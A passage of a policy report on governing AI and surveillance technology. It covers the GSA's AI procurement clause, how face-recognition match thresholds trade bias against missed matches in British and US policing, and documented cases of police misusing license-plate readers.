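GSA published a second version of its proposed clause on June 17, 2026. This version dropped the license for any lawful purpose. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the government could instead use the system for the purposes of the contract. The second version also dropped the bar on refusals based on discretionary policies.

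GSA kept the provision that put its clause ahead of a contractor's own policies and terms, but the provision now had less effect, because such a rule matters only when two documents conflict. A developer's ban on tracking people conflicts with a license to use the model for anything legal, but not with a contract to summarize grant applications.

According to Crowell & Moring, contractors also gained an exception for trade secrets, a cap on what they pay toward shutting a system down, and a right to written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government terminates a contract for cause. The draft also divided the companies behind a product into four roles. Alston & Bird says one of these covered integrators that configure models.

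BSA, a trade association for software companies, had asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts to keep output unbiased, and to recognize that developers and government customers share responsibility for meeting that requirement. The request is self-interested but has some merit, because an agency that writes a slanted system prompt or connects the model to a badly kept database can get biased answers from a model that was fine when delivered.

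### The clause that took effect in October

GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change that GSA's buyers can apply at once and that stays in force until the agency withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the deviation took effect on October 19, though contracting officers could use it earlier and could add it to existing contracts. More than 75 comments had come in over the summer. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that some commenters were relieved by the result but still worried about how it would work in practice.

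The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. A search of plate-reader records would not be covered, but a chatbot that summarizes those records probably would be. The clause does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally.

The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the clause takes precedence over any contractor policy, terms of service or click-through agreement that conflicts with it. GSA plainly had documents like a developer's usage policy in mind. As in June, though, a developer's ban gives way only if it conflicts with the clause, and Will's account of the final changes does not mention a return of the March license or the bar on refusals.

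Under the October terms, a contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, makes its output markedly more biased, or makes it less accurate or truthful. GSA was now treating at least some of a developer's restrictions as part of what it had paid for, whereas in March it had treated them mainly as an obstacle.

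Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven-day notice period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice may arrive after agency staff have been using the weaker model for some time. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and what harm the evaluation found. A contractor that never tests the model may never identify a change and so have nothing to report. Flock's agreement has the same weakness, since every remedy for misuse depends on somebody checking for it.

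The clause reserves the government's right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. According to Zava, the government can test the system as its own staff use it, with the agency's settings in place, and the contractor must make its best efforts to supply the tools. This matters because a model that behaves well in the developer's laboratory may behave differently with an agency's system prompt.

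According to Wiley, when compliance depends on how the agency configures and deploys the model, GSA requires the contractor to provide guidance, documentation and technical capability. The agency still chooses the settings, but the contractor must ensure that the agency can understand the choice and carry it out. A similar duty on Flock might have helped the Washington police departments that seemed confused by their sharing settings.

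GSA's clause also gives the government the right to suspend use of the model "at any time". The June draft allowed a suspension to last until the contractor had satisfactorily dealt with performance problems, which implied that a suspension required such problems. The final wording requires no reason, so the government can immediately stop using a model if it dislikes how the model behaves. If the government terminates the contract for cause, the contractor's share of the shutdown costs cannot exceed 25 percent of the order concerned. Flock's agreement instead gives the developer an express right to suspend the customer.

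None of these terms gives a contractor the right to stop an agency that is using the model badly. Nearly all the duties fall on the contractor. It must notify the government within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, but the clause mainly protects the government's data and the quality of its tools. It does little to protect the people whose records the government feeds into those tools.

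Two provisions might help those people indirectly. For systems that act in several steps on their own, the contractor must make available a summary of the actions the system recorded, the sources it drew on and which human reviewers had access, so far as the system keeps such records. Zava notes the clause's caveat that this is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but an investigator or a court could still use the summary to learn which files a system had opened. The other provision requires the contractor, when the contract ends, to permanently delete government data and anything it built from that data, including fine-tuned model weights, and to document the deletion. A city worried about what a vendor has learned from its residents could copy that wording.

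### Developers behind the contractor

Under the October clause, the prime contractor (the company that signs with the government) remains responsible even when it is an integrator reselling another company's model. It must use its best efforts to vet its subcontractors and must pass the obligations on to those that handle government data.

The June draft had tied those obligations to a company's role in building or running the system. Over the summer Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's head of external affairs, objected that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause adopts that principle. This is sensible for a chipmaker or a software library that never handles government data, but it may leave a more important gap. A developer whose model runs entirely on an agency's closed network might never handle government data either. The clause may then place no duties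 on the company that trained the model, which is also the only one that can easily retrain it.

Even a willing integrator depends on the developer. Zava gives the example of a developer retiring a model. Normally the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the replacement while the old model still runs, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days of learning about it and make its best efforts to get access to the successor. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before it retired one of its models on November 30, 2026, so an agency might have enough time in an ordinary case, but that depends on the developer's usual practice rather than GSA's clause.

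### One request under three versions

The differences are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a federal benefits agency orders a chatbot from an integrator, which builds it on another company's model. That company's usage policy, like Anthropic's, forbids using the model to suggest whom to investigate. The agency's order covers summarizing case files and drafting letters. An investigator uploads 400 tips about possible fraud and asks the chatbot to rank the people named in them by how likely they are to be guilty. Assume no law forbids this.

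If GSA had no clause, the developer's policy would apply through the integrator's contract. The model might refuse, a filter might block the answer, and the developer could cut off the integrator if the requests continued. The agency could ask for an exception or buy another product.

The March draft would have favored the agency at every step. The ranking is lawful, so the license covers it even though the order mentions only summaries and letters. The developer's ban conflicts with the license, so the license overrides it. If the chatbot declines because of that ban, the integrator has broken the contract. The investigator might still not get a ranking, because the model could refuse as a result of its training, and the integrator would be liable for a refusal that it did not design and could not remove. Obeying the government could also mean violating the integrator's agreement with the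 developer. It would make sense for an integrator to build on a model that refuses less, so the draft's main effect might have been on which models federal agencies ended up using.

The June draft changes the first step. It lets the government use the system for the contract's purposes, which are summaries and letters. Ranking suspects is not one of those purposes, so the ban doesn't conflict with the contract, and the agency has no grounds for complaint when the chatbot declines. If the order had included ranking fraud leads, the precedence provision would favor the agency, and the integrator would have sold something it could not supply. The agency would then have to give the integrator notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause.

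The final clause probably leads to the same answer, with some complications. Contractors must make reasonable efforts to design and configure the model so that it answers requests for factual information accurately and objectively, and acknowledges uncertainty where the information is incomplete. The investigator could fairly expect an answer to a factual question, such as which of the 400 tips give the same address. But a ranking by guilt is a judgment on unproven accusations, and a reply explaining how little the tips established would arguably comply with the clause. The agency's own tests could reveal that the model refuses to produce such rankings before anyone relied on the chatbot for casework. The agency could then suspend the product, but it still wouldn't get a ranking.

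If the developer gives in and relaxes the model's restrictions for this customer, that would be a material weakening of the model's behavioral constraints. The contractor would have to report it within seven days to the government, which had asked for the change. The notice would be more useful to another agency that uses the same model, did not want the change and might not otherwise learn of it. The 400 people in the tips would not be notified under any of the three versions.

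The broad license in March would have postponed the argument over such a request until an investigator typed it. The later texts give more weight to the order itself, so an agency that wants to rank suspects has a reason to say so in writing before it buys. At that point either side can still decline the deal, and the agency should already have the developer's policy on file if it has followed M-26-04.

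## Who should choose the match threshold in face recognition

The federal clause leaves the settings to the agency and requires the contractor to explain them. Face recognition is a good test of that arrangement because its most important setting is a single number, the match threshold. An agency can easily change the number, and a laboratory can measure the effect.

### What the threshold does

Face-recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and compares it with the sets for other faces. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software reports a possible match if the score is above the threshold. The score isn't the probability that the two photographs show the same person. Each product also has its own scale, so a threshold of 0.8 in one system may be stricter or looser than 0.8 in another.

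Suppose police compare a picture of a robber with one million arrest photographs, and the robber has never been arrested, so the search should return nobody. At a threshold where the software wrongly matches one pair in 100,000, it will return about 10 innocent people. At a stricter threshold, where it wrongly matches one pair in 10 million, it will return about one innocent person for every ten such searches. But if the robber is in the database and the picture is blurred and taken at a bad angle, the true match may also score below the stricter threshold, leaving the police with no match.

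The size of the database matters as much as the threshold. At a false match rate of one in 10 million, a search of 10,000 photographs would return an innocent person about once in a thousand searches.

### Amazon's advice to the police

In July 2018 the ACLU used Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, to compare all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs. The ACLU left the match threshold at Amazon's default of 80 percent. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40 percent of the 28 were people of color, who made up about 20 percent of Congress.

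The test involved more than 13 million comparisons, so its 28 errors amount to about one in 480,000. But the rate that matters to the person in the photograph is the share of members who got a false match, which was about one in twenty.

Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting, saying that 80 percent was fine for finding chairs or hot dogs in pictures but that police should use 99 percent. It reported running a search of members of Congress against more than 850,000 faces at 99 percent, with no false matches. Amazon's answer was reasonable about the technology, but a police department that never changed the default would still have been searching at 80 percent. Rekognition ran on Amazon's servers, so the company could have refused police searches below 99 percent instead of advising against them.

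One known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it neither set nor used a threshold. Its investigators saw the five closest faces and judged for themselves whether any was the right person. A system set up this way always returns faces, even if the suspect isn't in the database.

Amazon had recommended a match threshold to police, but in June 2020 it barred them from using Rekognition's face comparison for a year and said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the ban until further notice.

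### The British test

British police forces share the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office bought the software, a 2020 version of a product from the German company Cognitec, and then commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test it.

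The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras and some of them police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's own reference picture was in the database, and in 3,914 it was not. With no threshold at all, the best match was the right person in all but three of the first group. The threshold matters mainly for the second group, where any candidate is wrong. These are the results in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025):

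| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | Searches that returned only wrong people | The same, for Black women | The same, for white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The first column of results comes from searches for people who were in the database, and the other columns come from searches for people who were not. All the rates are per search, not per comparison.

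Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the wrong results by more than nine tenths and loses less than one true match in a hundred. Raising it to 0.90 removes the remaining wrong results but loses about seven more true matches in a hundred. At 0.90 the software found 98 percent of Asian volunteers, but 91 percent of white volunteers and 87 percent of Black volunteers.

The people at risk from a false match are those in the database, because one of them may become a suspect in a crime committed by someone who looks similar. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph, so whom the police search for affects who is wrongly matched. The laboratory calculated that this effect can be larger than that of the software's own bias. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 percent of the top wrong candidates when the searches covered every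 group equally, but 9 percent when the searches followed the pattern of arrests.

The national database holds 19 million photographs, about a hundred times more than the test database. If false matches rise in proportion, a threshold of 0.80 would return nearly three wrong people per search on average, and a threshold of 0.85 would return about one wrong person every five searches. These are rough estimates, because the test database held equal numbers of each group and the national one does not. The test produced no false matches at 0.90, but searches of the national database could still produce some at that threshold.

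### The threshold goes up and comes back down

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

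According to council documents seen by the reporters, the higher threshold cut the share of searches returning possible matches from 56 percent to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean about 10,000 fewer searches a month with a possible match. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

With a drop that large, the lost candidates probably included real suspects. The volunteers in the test had mostly clear photographs, while police often start from poor camera footage, which lowers the scores of true matches as well as false ones. But some of the lost candidates must have been wrong, and the reported figures don't separate the two, so the fall from 56 to 14 percent doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost.

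The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use. According to the Home Office's summary, the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches at the operational setting. If that figure comes from the laboratory's main results, the threshold is about 0.80 or lower. At those settings, at least 9.9 percent of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody else. The Home Office said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances".

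The public could not have objected to the reversal, because the Home Office did not publish the findings until December 4, 2025. Neither could the data-protection regulator, the ICO. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Two elected police commissioners, speaking for their national association, the APCC, said police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

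### The officer who checks the match

The best defense of the lower threshold is that the software only suggests candidates. A trained operator checks each one, then an investigating officer checks again and must find other evidence before acting. If both do their jobs, a false candidate wastes a few minutes, while a missed match may leave a rapist free. Wilding and Boffey found that by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, although nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match.

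The record since then is worse. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, notes that this kind of search was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. In November 2026 the police inspectorate, which had examined the searches at the Home Office's request, reported that some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes the findings. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action, and some users searched with blurred photographs or pictures of several people at once. The inspectors also found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, and some people were at risk of a false match only for that reason.

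American police have made similar mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a Tennessee grandmother who spent nearly six months in jail after a wrong match.

Human checking is also weakest where the threshold does the most harm, because a false candidate with a high score looks like the suspect, and an officer comparing two similar faces may agree with the software. The more candidates a search returns from a huge database, the more likely it is that one of them looks convincing.

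### The replacement software

The Home Office has chosen software from the French company Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and found that the software neither missed the right person nor returned a wrong one at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's scale. Outside that range, accuracy differed between groups. At 7727 the software found 97.4 percent of Asian volunteers and 92.5 percent of Black volunteers, and at 2010 it was more likely to return wrong people when the volunteer was young.

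So better software makes the threshold much easier to choose, but someone still has to choose it. The range of thresholds that produce no errors is also likely to be narrower in a database of 19 million, because more comparisons give more chances for a lookalike to score highly.

In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test the new software in operations early in 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on November 4, 2026, promised the software to forces "from next year". By then, more than two years will have passed since police chiefs learned of the bias. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec had updated the 2020 version several times, so a quicker remedy may have been available. The trade-off the forces saw between reducing bias and getting leads was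 partly a result of running old software.

### London's published number

London's Metropolitan Police also uses live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare their faces with a watchlist of wanted people. The force uses software from the Japanese company NEC at a threshold of 0.6, and both the threshold and the test behind it are public. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested that software too. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge, false matches at 0.6 or above were very rare and did not differ significantly by race, age or sex. Computer Weekly reported that false matches were more common at 0.58 and 0.56, and that significantly more of them involved Black people.

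These results give the force a reason to keep the threshold at 0.6 and let everyone else tell if it doesn't. The Minderoo researchers point out that the test came after many deployments, and that ten trials between 2016 and 2019 had used 0.55. The later evidence suggests that those trials would have worked worse for Black people than for white people, but the police did not have it at the time.

POST reports that in 2024–25 the London system produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, and that they led to 962 arrests. The ten false alerts were about 0.5 percent of all alerts and 0.0003 percent of the faces scanned. Police forces tend to prefer the smaller figure, but the larger one is more useful to someone an officer has just stopped, because it gives the chance that the alert is wrong. That chance is low, but Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, says officers detained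 him for 30 minutes after a false alert while he proved who he was. He has taken the force to court.

The comparison favors live systems a little because a watchlist is much smaller than the national database. At the port of Holyhead in November 2025, the government searched lists of 1,942 and 4,867 people at a threshold of 0.64, according to its table *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*. With so few comparisons per face, a strict threshold is easier to maintain. Live systems also make it easier to find errors, because an officer speaks to the person within minutes and learns whether the alert was right. In a retrospective search, an officer may dismiss a wrong candidate without telling anyone, or investigate the person for weeks.

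Publishing the threshold at least lets outsiders do their own analysis. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a Green member of the London Assembly, compares her own tracking of deployments with the account the police published. But no law requires London to keep the threshold at 0.6, and other forces choose their own. Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, says the police in England and Wales are "marking their own homework" on accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

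### Knowing the error rate and knowing the task

The developer built and tested the software, which is a reason to let it choose the threshold, but the error rate also depends on the agency's database and photographs. Amazon could show that a 99 percent threshold worked on its own collection of faces, but it could not know how that setting would work on a county's arrest photographs and footage from a gas station. The most useful figures in the British case came from an independent laboratory that tested the product on police photographs.

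The agency knows what each search is for. A detective trying to identify a body or find a missing child has good reason to set a low threshold and accept a long list of doubtful candidates, because a false match does little harm. A low threshold also makes more sense for a murder, where several detectives can check each name, than for a shoplifting case with one busy officer. No developer can anticipate these differences, and a single national threshold would ignore them.

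However, in autumn 2024 the British police chiefs had both the laboratory's results and knowledge of how their forces used the searches, and they still went back to the more biased setting. A missed match shows up in a force's own results as an unsolved crime, while a false match harms someone in the database who may never learn why an officer called. An agency that bears the consequences only of missed matches will tend to set the threshold too low, however well informed it is.

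Essex Police is a partial counterexample. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the force paused its live cameras before the regulator's audit, after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. Some agencies restrain themselves, but this is probably easier when a false match means confronting a stranger in the street.

### What a fixed minimum would cost

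If a law sets a minimum standard, it should cap the error rate rather than fix a match score. Current systems would need a score of 0.6 for one product and more than 3000 for another, and the right score could change with each software update. The law might require that no more than one search in a thousand return an innocent person, for any demographic group, in an independent test on a database as large as the agency's own. The agency could then choose any threshold that met the cap.

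Such a cap would leave some crimes unsolved. In the British test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about seven true matches in a hundred, and the loss would be larger with poor camera footage. The victims of those crimes would be worse off so that people in the database could be protected. The rule would also need an exception for identifying bodies and missing people, and it would have to cover searches like Washington County's, or a police force could avoid the threshold by asking for the five closest faces.

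Part of the loss of leads under a higher threshold would be temporary. If the higher British threshold had stayed in place, forces short of leads would have had a strong reason to press for better software, and the Idemia results suggest that better software can remove most of the conflict. Returning to the old setting removed that pressure.

Britain now plans a law, a code of practice and a watchdog that could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a police force from using face recognition. The Home Office says police must use only technology that has passed independent tests for bias, but its announcement set no maximum error rate and did not require forces to publish their thresholds. The same software can pass a bias test at one threshold and fail at another, so testing is not enough without a rule about the threshold. The government will write the code in consultation with the watchdog,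 and it also buys the software and shares responsibility for the database with the police chiefs.

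## Documented misuse of license-plate readers

In most documented misuse of license-plate readers, the cameras read the right plate and the system returned the right car, but the search was improper. When face recognition points to an innocent person, by contrast, the software has made a mistake.

Some of these searches broke the rules of the officer's own department, usually because the officer wanted to follow a wife, a girlfriend or a former partner. Others were acceptable to the department that ran them but broke the law of the state where the cameras stood or the policy of the town that paid for them. A police chief in Illinois can fire one of the department's own officers for stalking someone but has no authority over a sheriff's deputy in Texas.

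### What the two main counts measure

The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) counted at least 50 law-enforcement officers whom authorities had accused or charged over unauthorized use of plate readers. Courts had since convicted some of them. Its reporters read thousands of pages of police and court records and interviewed seven alleged victims. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, a former partner, a former partner's new partner or a woman the officer wanted to meet. In other cases the authorities had not named the target. The count includes only cases in which someone noticed the searches and an authority acted.

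Within about a week, the reporters had confirmed more than a dozen further cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. By late September, the newspaper had counted at least 100 police employees, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026). The count probably grew because people were looking for cases, not because misuse doubled in seven weeks. The Indianapolis prosecutor, Ryan Mears, said the newspaper had prompted much of the investigation there.

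The other main source is the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), which covers automated license plate readers (ALPRs). It listed 197 incidents, with entries up to September 2026. The institute is suing two cities over their cameras, so it has an interest in listing many incidents, but it links each entry to a news report or public record. The database covers only fixed cameras, not readers mounted on patrol cars.

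The 197 incidents cover a broader category than the newspaper's cases. The institute sorts them into stalking, other personal use, "other misuse" such as unauthorized sharing, and error. Roughly 30 are errors, in which a camera misread a plate or an officer misunderstood the data. In Toledo, Ohio, a camera misread a 7 as a 2, and officers held an innocent driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours, though nobody was abusing the system. The institute also reports that cameras in Roseville, California, misread the plate in 71 percent of 1,427 alerts over two years. About a thousand wrong alerts in one city is hard to reconcile with Langley's figure of fewer than nine errors per million alerts, unless officers rarely report the mistakes they catch.

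The institute's entries also vary in scale. Five officers in Albany, Georgia, account for five entries, while one entry covers hundreds of protest-related searches by police agencies across the country. The two counts overlap because the newspaper's count includes some cases that the institute compiled first.

Neither count gives a rate of misuse. David Ulevitch, a partner at Flock's investor Andreessen Horowitz, told the newspaper that its 40-odd Flock cases were "an infinitesimally small number" compared with the hundreds of thousands of officers in the country. Dividing the 46 Flock cases by the company's 140,000 active users gives about one in 3,000, but the cases span several years, the user figure is monthly, and the count omits officers who weren't caught. According to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, internal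 investigations uncovered only a few of the dozens of stalking cases it analyzed. Most came to light because a victim went to the police, which requires the victim to suspect something.

Departments that check for misuse sometimes find several offenders at once, as Savannah, Albany and Indianapolis did. These cases don't establish a much higher rate of misuse, because departments that check and find nothing seldom make the news. In Niceville, Florida, the police chief said an audit had found one offender, but that person, who ran 192 improper searches, said "pretty much everybody" in the department misused the system. Measuring the rate would require choosing departments at random and examining every search in each by the same method, which neither the newspaper nor the institute attempted.

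State law also affects who gets counted. At least eight states have made misuse of plate readers a crime, including Georgia, which has a large share of the institute's entries. In Idaho, a sheriff searched for his wife's car hundreds of times and said he was checking the system's reliability. The attorney general, Raúl Labrador, did not prosecute and said misuse was not a standalone crime there. Misuse in Georgia is therefore more likely than misuse in Idaho to lead to a criminal charge that a reporter can find.

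### Cases involving other makers' cameras

Flock's cameras were involved in 46 of the newspaper's first 50 cases. In Florida, a deputy added an actress to a watch list in a rival system called Guardian and nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her. Prosecutors in Kansas accused a detective in Bonner Springs of tracking his estranged wife with ELSAG, a system made by the security contractor Leonardo. The Institute for Justice attributes all but about 15 of its 197 incidents to Flock, but its labels are not always reliable. It lists the Bonner Springs case under Flock, and three of the four entries that name another maker are errors. The fourth is the Florida deputy's case.

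These figures don't establish that Flock's cameras are misused more often than other makers' cameras. Flock owns most of the readers that volunteers have mapped, so it would account for most cases even if misuse were equally common across makers. Its cases are also easier to find because a website called Have I Been Flocked collects the search logs that some departments have released. Several victims discovered the surveillance by searching for their own plates there.

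### Officers who broke their department's rules

A sheriff's lieutenant in Colleton County, South Carolina, ran more than 2,700 unauthorized license-plate searches in a year, about seven a day, according to Putman's *S.C. lieutenant fired after Flock audit finds 2,700 unauthorized ALPR searches*. He looked up himself, friends, other deputies and former associates. A captain had been auditing searches by hand, but the office discovered the misuse only in August 2026, the day after it switched on Flock's audit tool. The sheriff fired the lieutenant a week later. A second lieutenant lost his job the same month over 62 searches for his spouse and other people he knew.

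The officers committed the breach, and the office's own rule failed because manual audits did not catch it. A tighter sharing setting would not have stopped a lieutenant with a valid login from searching his own office's system. The sheriff has since ended deputies' standing access. The sheriff or chief deputy now grants access for a specific case, and the office audits the deputy's use when the case closes. That would have stopped a lieutenant with no case to name, though it causes some delay for everyone else.

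New Bedford, Massachusetts, had clearer written rules. The New Bedford Light's *New Bedford police internal affairs reports detail Flock misuse* describes two investigations from the summer of 2026. One officer searched her girlfriend's plate 658 times between January and late July, continuing after they broke up, and searched the plate of the woman's new partner 229 times in about six weeks. She entered "traffic infraction" as the reason for most searches of the first plate and all searches of the second. She told investigators she had been working on a drug case, but they found no evidence of one, and the informant she named denied giving her the tip. A sergeant who had signed a memorandum explicitly banning personal use searched the plate of a woman he was dating, giving reasons such as "hit and run" and "welfare check".

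The police chief recommended firing both. The New Bedford Light reported that a judge extended an abuse prevention order against the first officer for six months and barred her from possessing a firearm, although she testified that the searches were professional.

Three limits failed in New Bedford. The officers broke the rules, and the department did not check, although its policy said that audits "should" take place regularly. The third failure was in the product. The first officer said she had used a "recent" tab that filled in her earlier reason again. If so, the software made it easier to get around the requirement to enter a reason, which Flock itself had made compulsory.

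Requiring a case number would have been a better safeguard than requiring a reason, although the officer could have copied the number of a real traffic case. A supervisor could have looked up that case and asked why it needed 658 searches, but could not look up "traffic infraction". Blocking repeated searches of one plate would be cruder, because it could also stop legitimate ones. The department investigated a detective who had searched one plate more than 70 times in July under "welfare check", and concluded that all the detective's searches were legitimate. Locking only the first officer's account might not have stopped her, because a colleague admitted running searches for her without asking why.

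The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, who should have enforced the rules on plate readers, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. Many of the searches took place between midnight and four in the morning. He admitted to Bakely by text message that he had used a Flock camera and promised not to look again. In August 2025, a judge denied Bakely a restraining order for lack of evidence. State investigators arrested the chief that November on charges that included stalking and plate-reader misuse, and he died before a trial.

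The police chief could presumably have relaxed any setting that his department controlled. Georgia applied its criminal law to him, but only after Bakely had been under surveillance for more than a year. Stopping him sooner would have required a limit from outside the department, such as a warrant requirement or regular audits by another agency. A Flock spokesman told The Washington Post that the company is not "capable or responsible for mandating a warrant."

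Mears, the Indianapolis prosecutor, doubts that better settings are enough. ABC News' *5 Indianapolis police officers charged with misusing license plate readers* (2026) reported that he charged five officers with felonies and misdemeanors in September 2026. One of them searched for his ex-wife's plate more than 1,000 times, and told investigators that he had used the login of a colleague who had signed in on his laptop. Mears said that many of the proposed guardrails "would not have prevented the behaviors and actions we see here today", and asked whether the system needed independent or judicial oversight. He did not say which guardrails he meant. Requiring a case number would at least have forced the officers to invent or borrow one, but a log entry under a colleague's name would point an auditor to the wrong person.

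### Searches of activists and critics

Some improper searches target people who have criticized or complained about the police, rather than people from an officer's private life. In Akron, Ohio, an analyst and an officer tracked an activist who had criticized the police, and entered "activist recording" as the reason. In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, several deputies ran more than 100 searches of a man's car, allegedly in retaliation for a complaint he had filed against one of them. The Institute for Justice describes both cases.

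The Akron search violated department policy, so the failure again lay with the people who ran it and whoever should have been checking. But because the people who ran the search were candid about their purpose, a filter like the one Flock built for Illinois could have stopped them if it had included the right words. A supervisor who shares their grievance is unlikely to ask for such a filter or to read the logs afterward.

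### The Texas search for a woman who had had an abortion

In May 2025 an officer at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman's car on more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country. According to EFF, the officer gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". 404 Media first reported the search in *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman*. The search covered 6,809 camera networks, including some in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

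Sheriff Adam King said the woman's family feared she might bleed to death after ending the pregnancy herself. Flock repeated this and, as quoted in 404 Media's *Police Said They Surveilled Woman Who Had an Abortion for Her 'Safety,'* said she was a missing person who "was never under criminal investigation". Records that EFF published in October 2025 contradict both accounts. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus", logged evidence of the abortion and consulted prosecutors about possibly charging her. The Record noted that the investigation began two weeks after the abortion, which makes an emergency over bleeding hard to believe. According to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock to Search*, the woman's abusive partner had instigated the investigation.

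Unlike the officer in New Bedford, the Texas officer seems to have broken no rule of his own office, since the sheriff defended the search. Flock's contracts did not prevent the search either. The company's usual definition of a permitted purpose covers anything the law permits, but that phrase alone does not establish whether Texas or Illinois law applies when a Texas officer searches an Illinois camera.

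The sharing setting was the limit that could have worked, because any department in Washington or Illinois that had left National Lookup would have kept its own cameras out of the search. A filter for prohibited words would have caught the officer's actual entry but not "missing person", which is how Flock later described the case. Flock's newer option to limit outside searches by offense has the same weakness, because it relies on the searcher to name the offense honestly.

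A ban based on where the searcher works avoids this weakness. 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool After ICE and Abortion Searches* reported that, after the Texas case and other revelations, Flock stopped out-of-state agencies from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia, but not Washington. The ban can also hinder serious investigations, because it stops a Texas detective from searching Illinois cameras for a kidnapper's car.

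### Immigration searches and Flock's federal pilots

According to the same report, local police had repeatedly run searches around the country on behalf of ICE. Immigration agents could therefore get search results without a Flock account if a local officer was willing to help. Some federal agencies also had their own accounts, which Flock had not made clear to its customers.

Langley (2025) wrote in *Ensuring Local Compliance* on August 25 that some of Flock's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". Flock had no contract with the Department of Homeland Security, but it had run limited pilots with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, aimed at human trafficking and fentanyl. The company had not created separate permissions for federal users. Langley said Flock had paused all its federal pilots the week before.

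The Border Patrol searches that researchers found in Washington state ran from May to August 2025, which is consistent with when the pilots ended. According to the Institute for Justice, an audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that Customs and Border Protection had gained access to that state's plate data in violation of state law.

The main failure here was in the product. Illinois had a law and, since June, Flock's word filter, but the filter misses vague entries. Towns had no setting to exclude federal agencies as a group, and might not have known that any had access. The law still helped, because it made the access a violation that state auditors could report.

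Flock then put federal agencies in their own user category, said it would no longer add them to statewide or nationwide lookups, and promised that sharing requests and audits would identify them as federal. These changes would probably have stopped the access that the Illinois audit found, but not searches that local officers ran for federal agencies as favors.

### Access that the city had not approved

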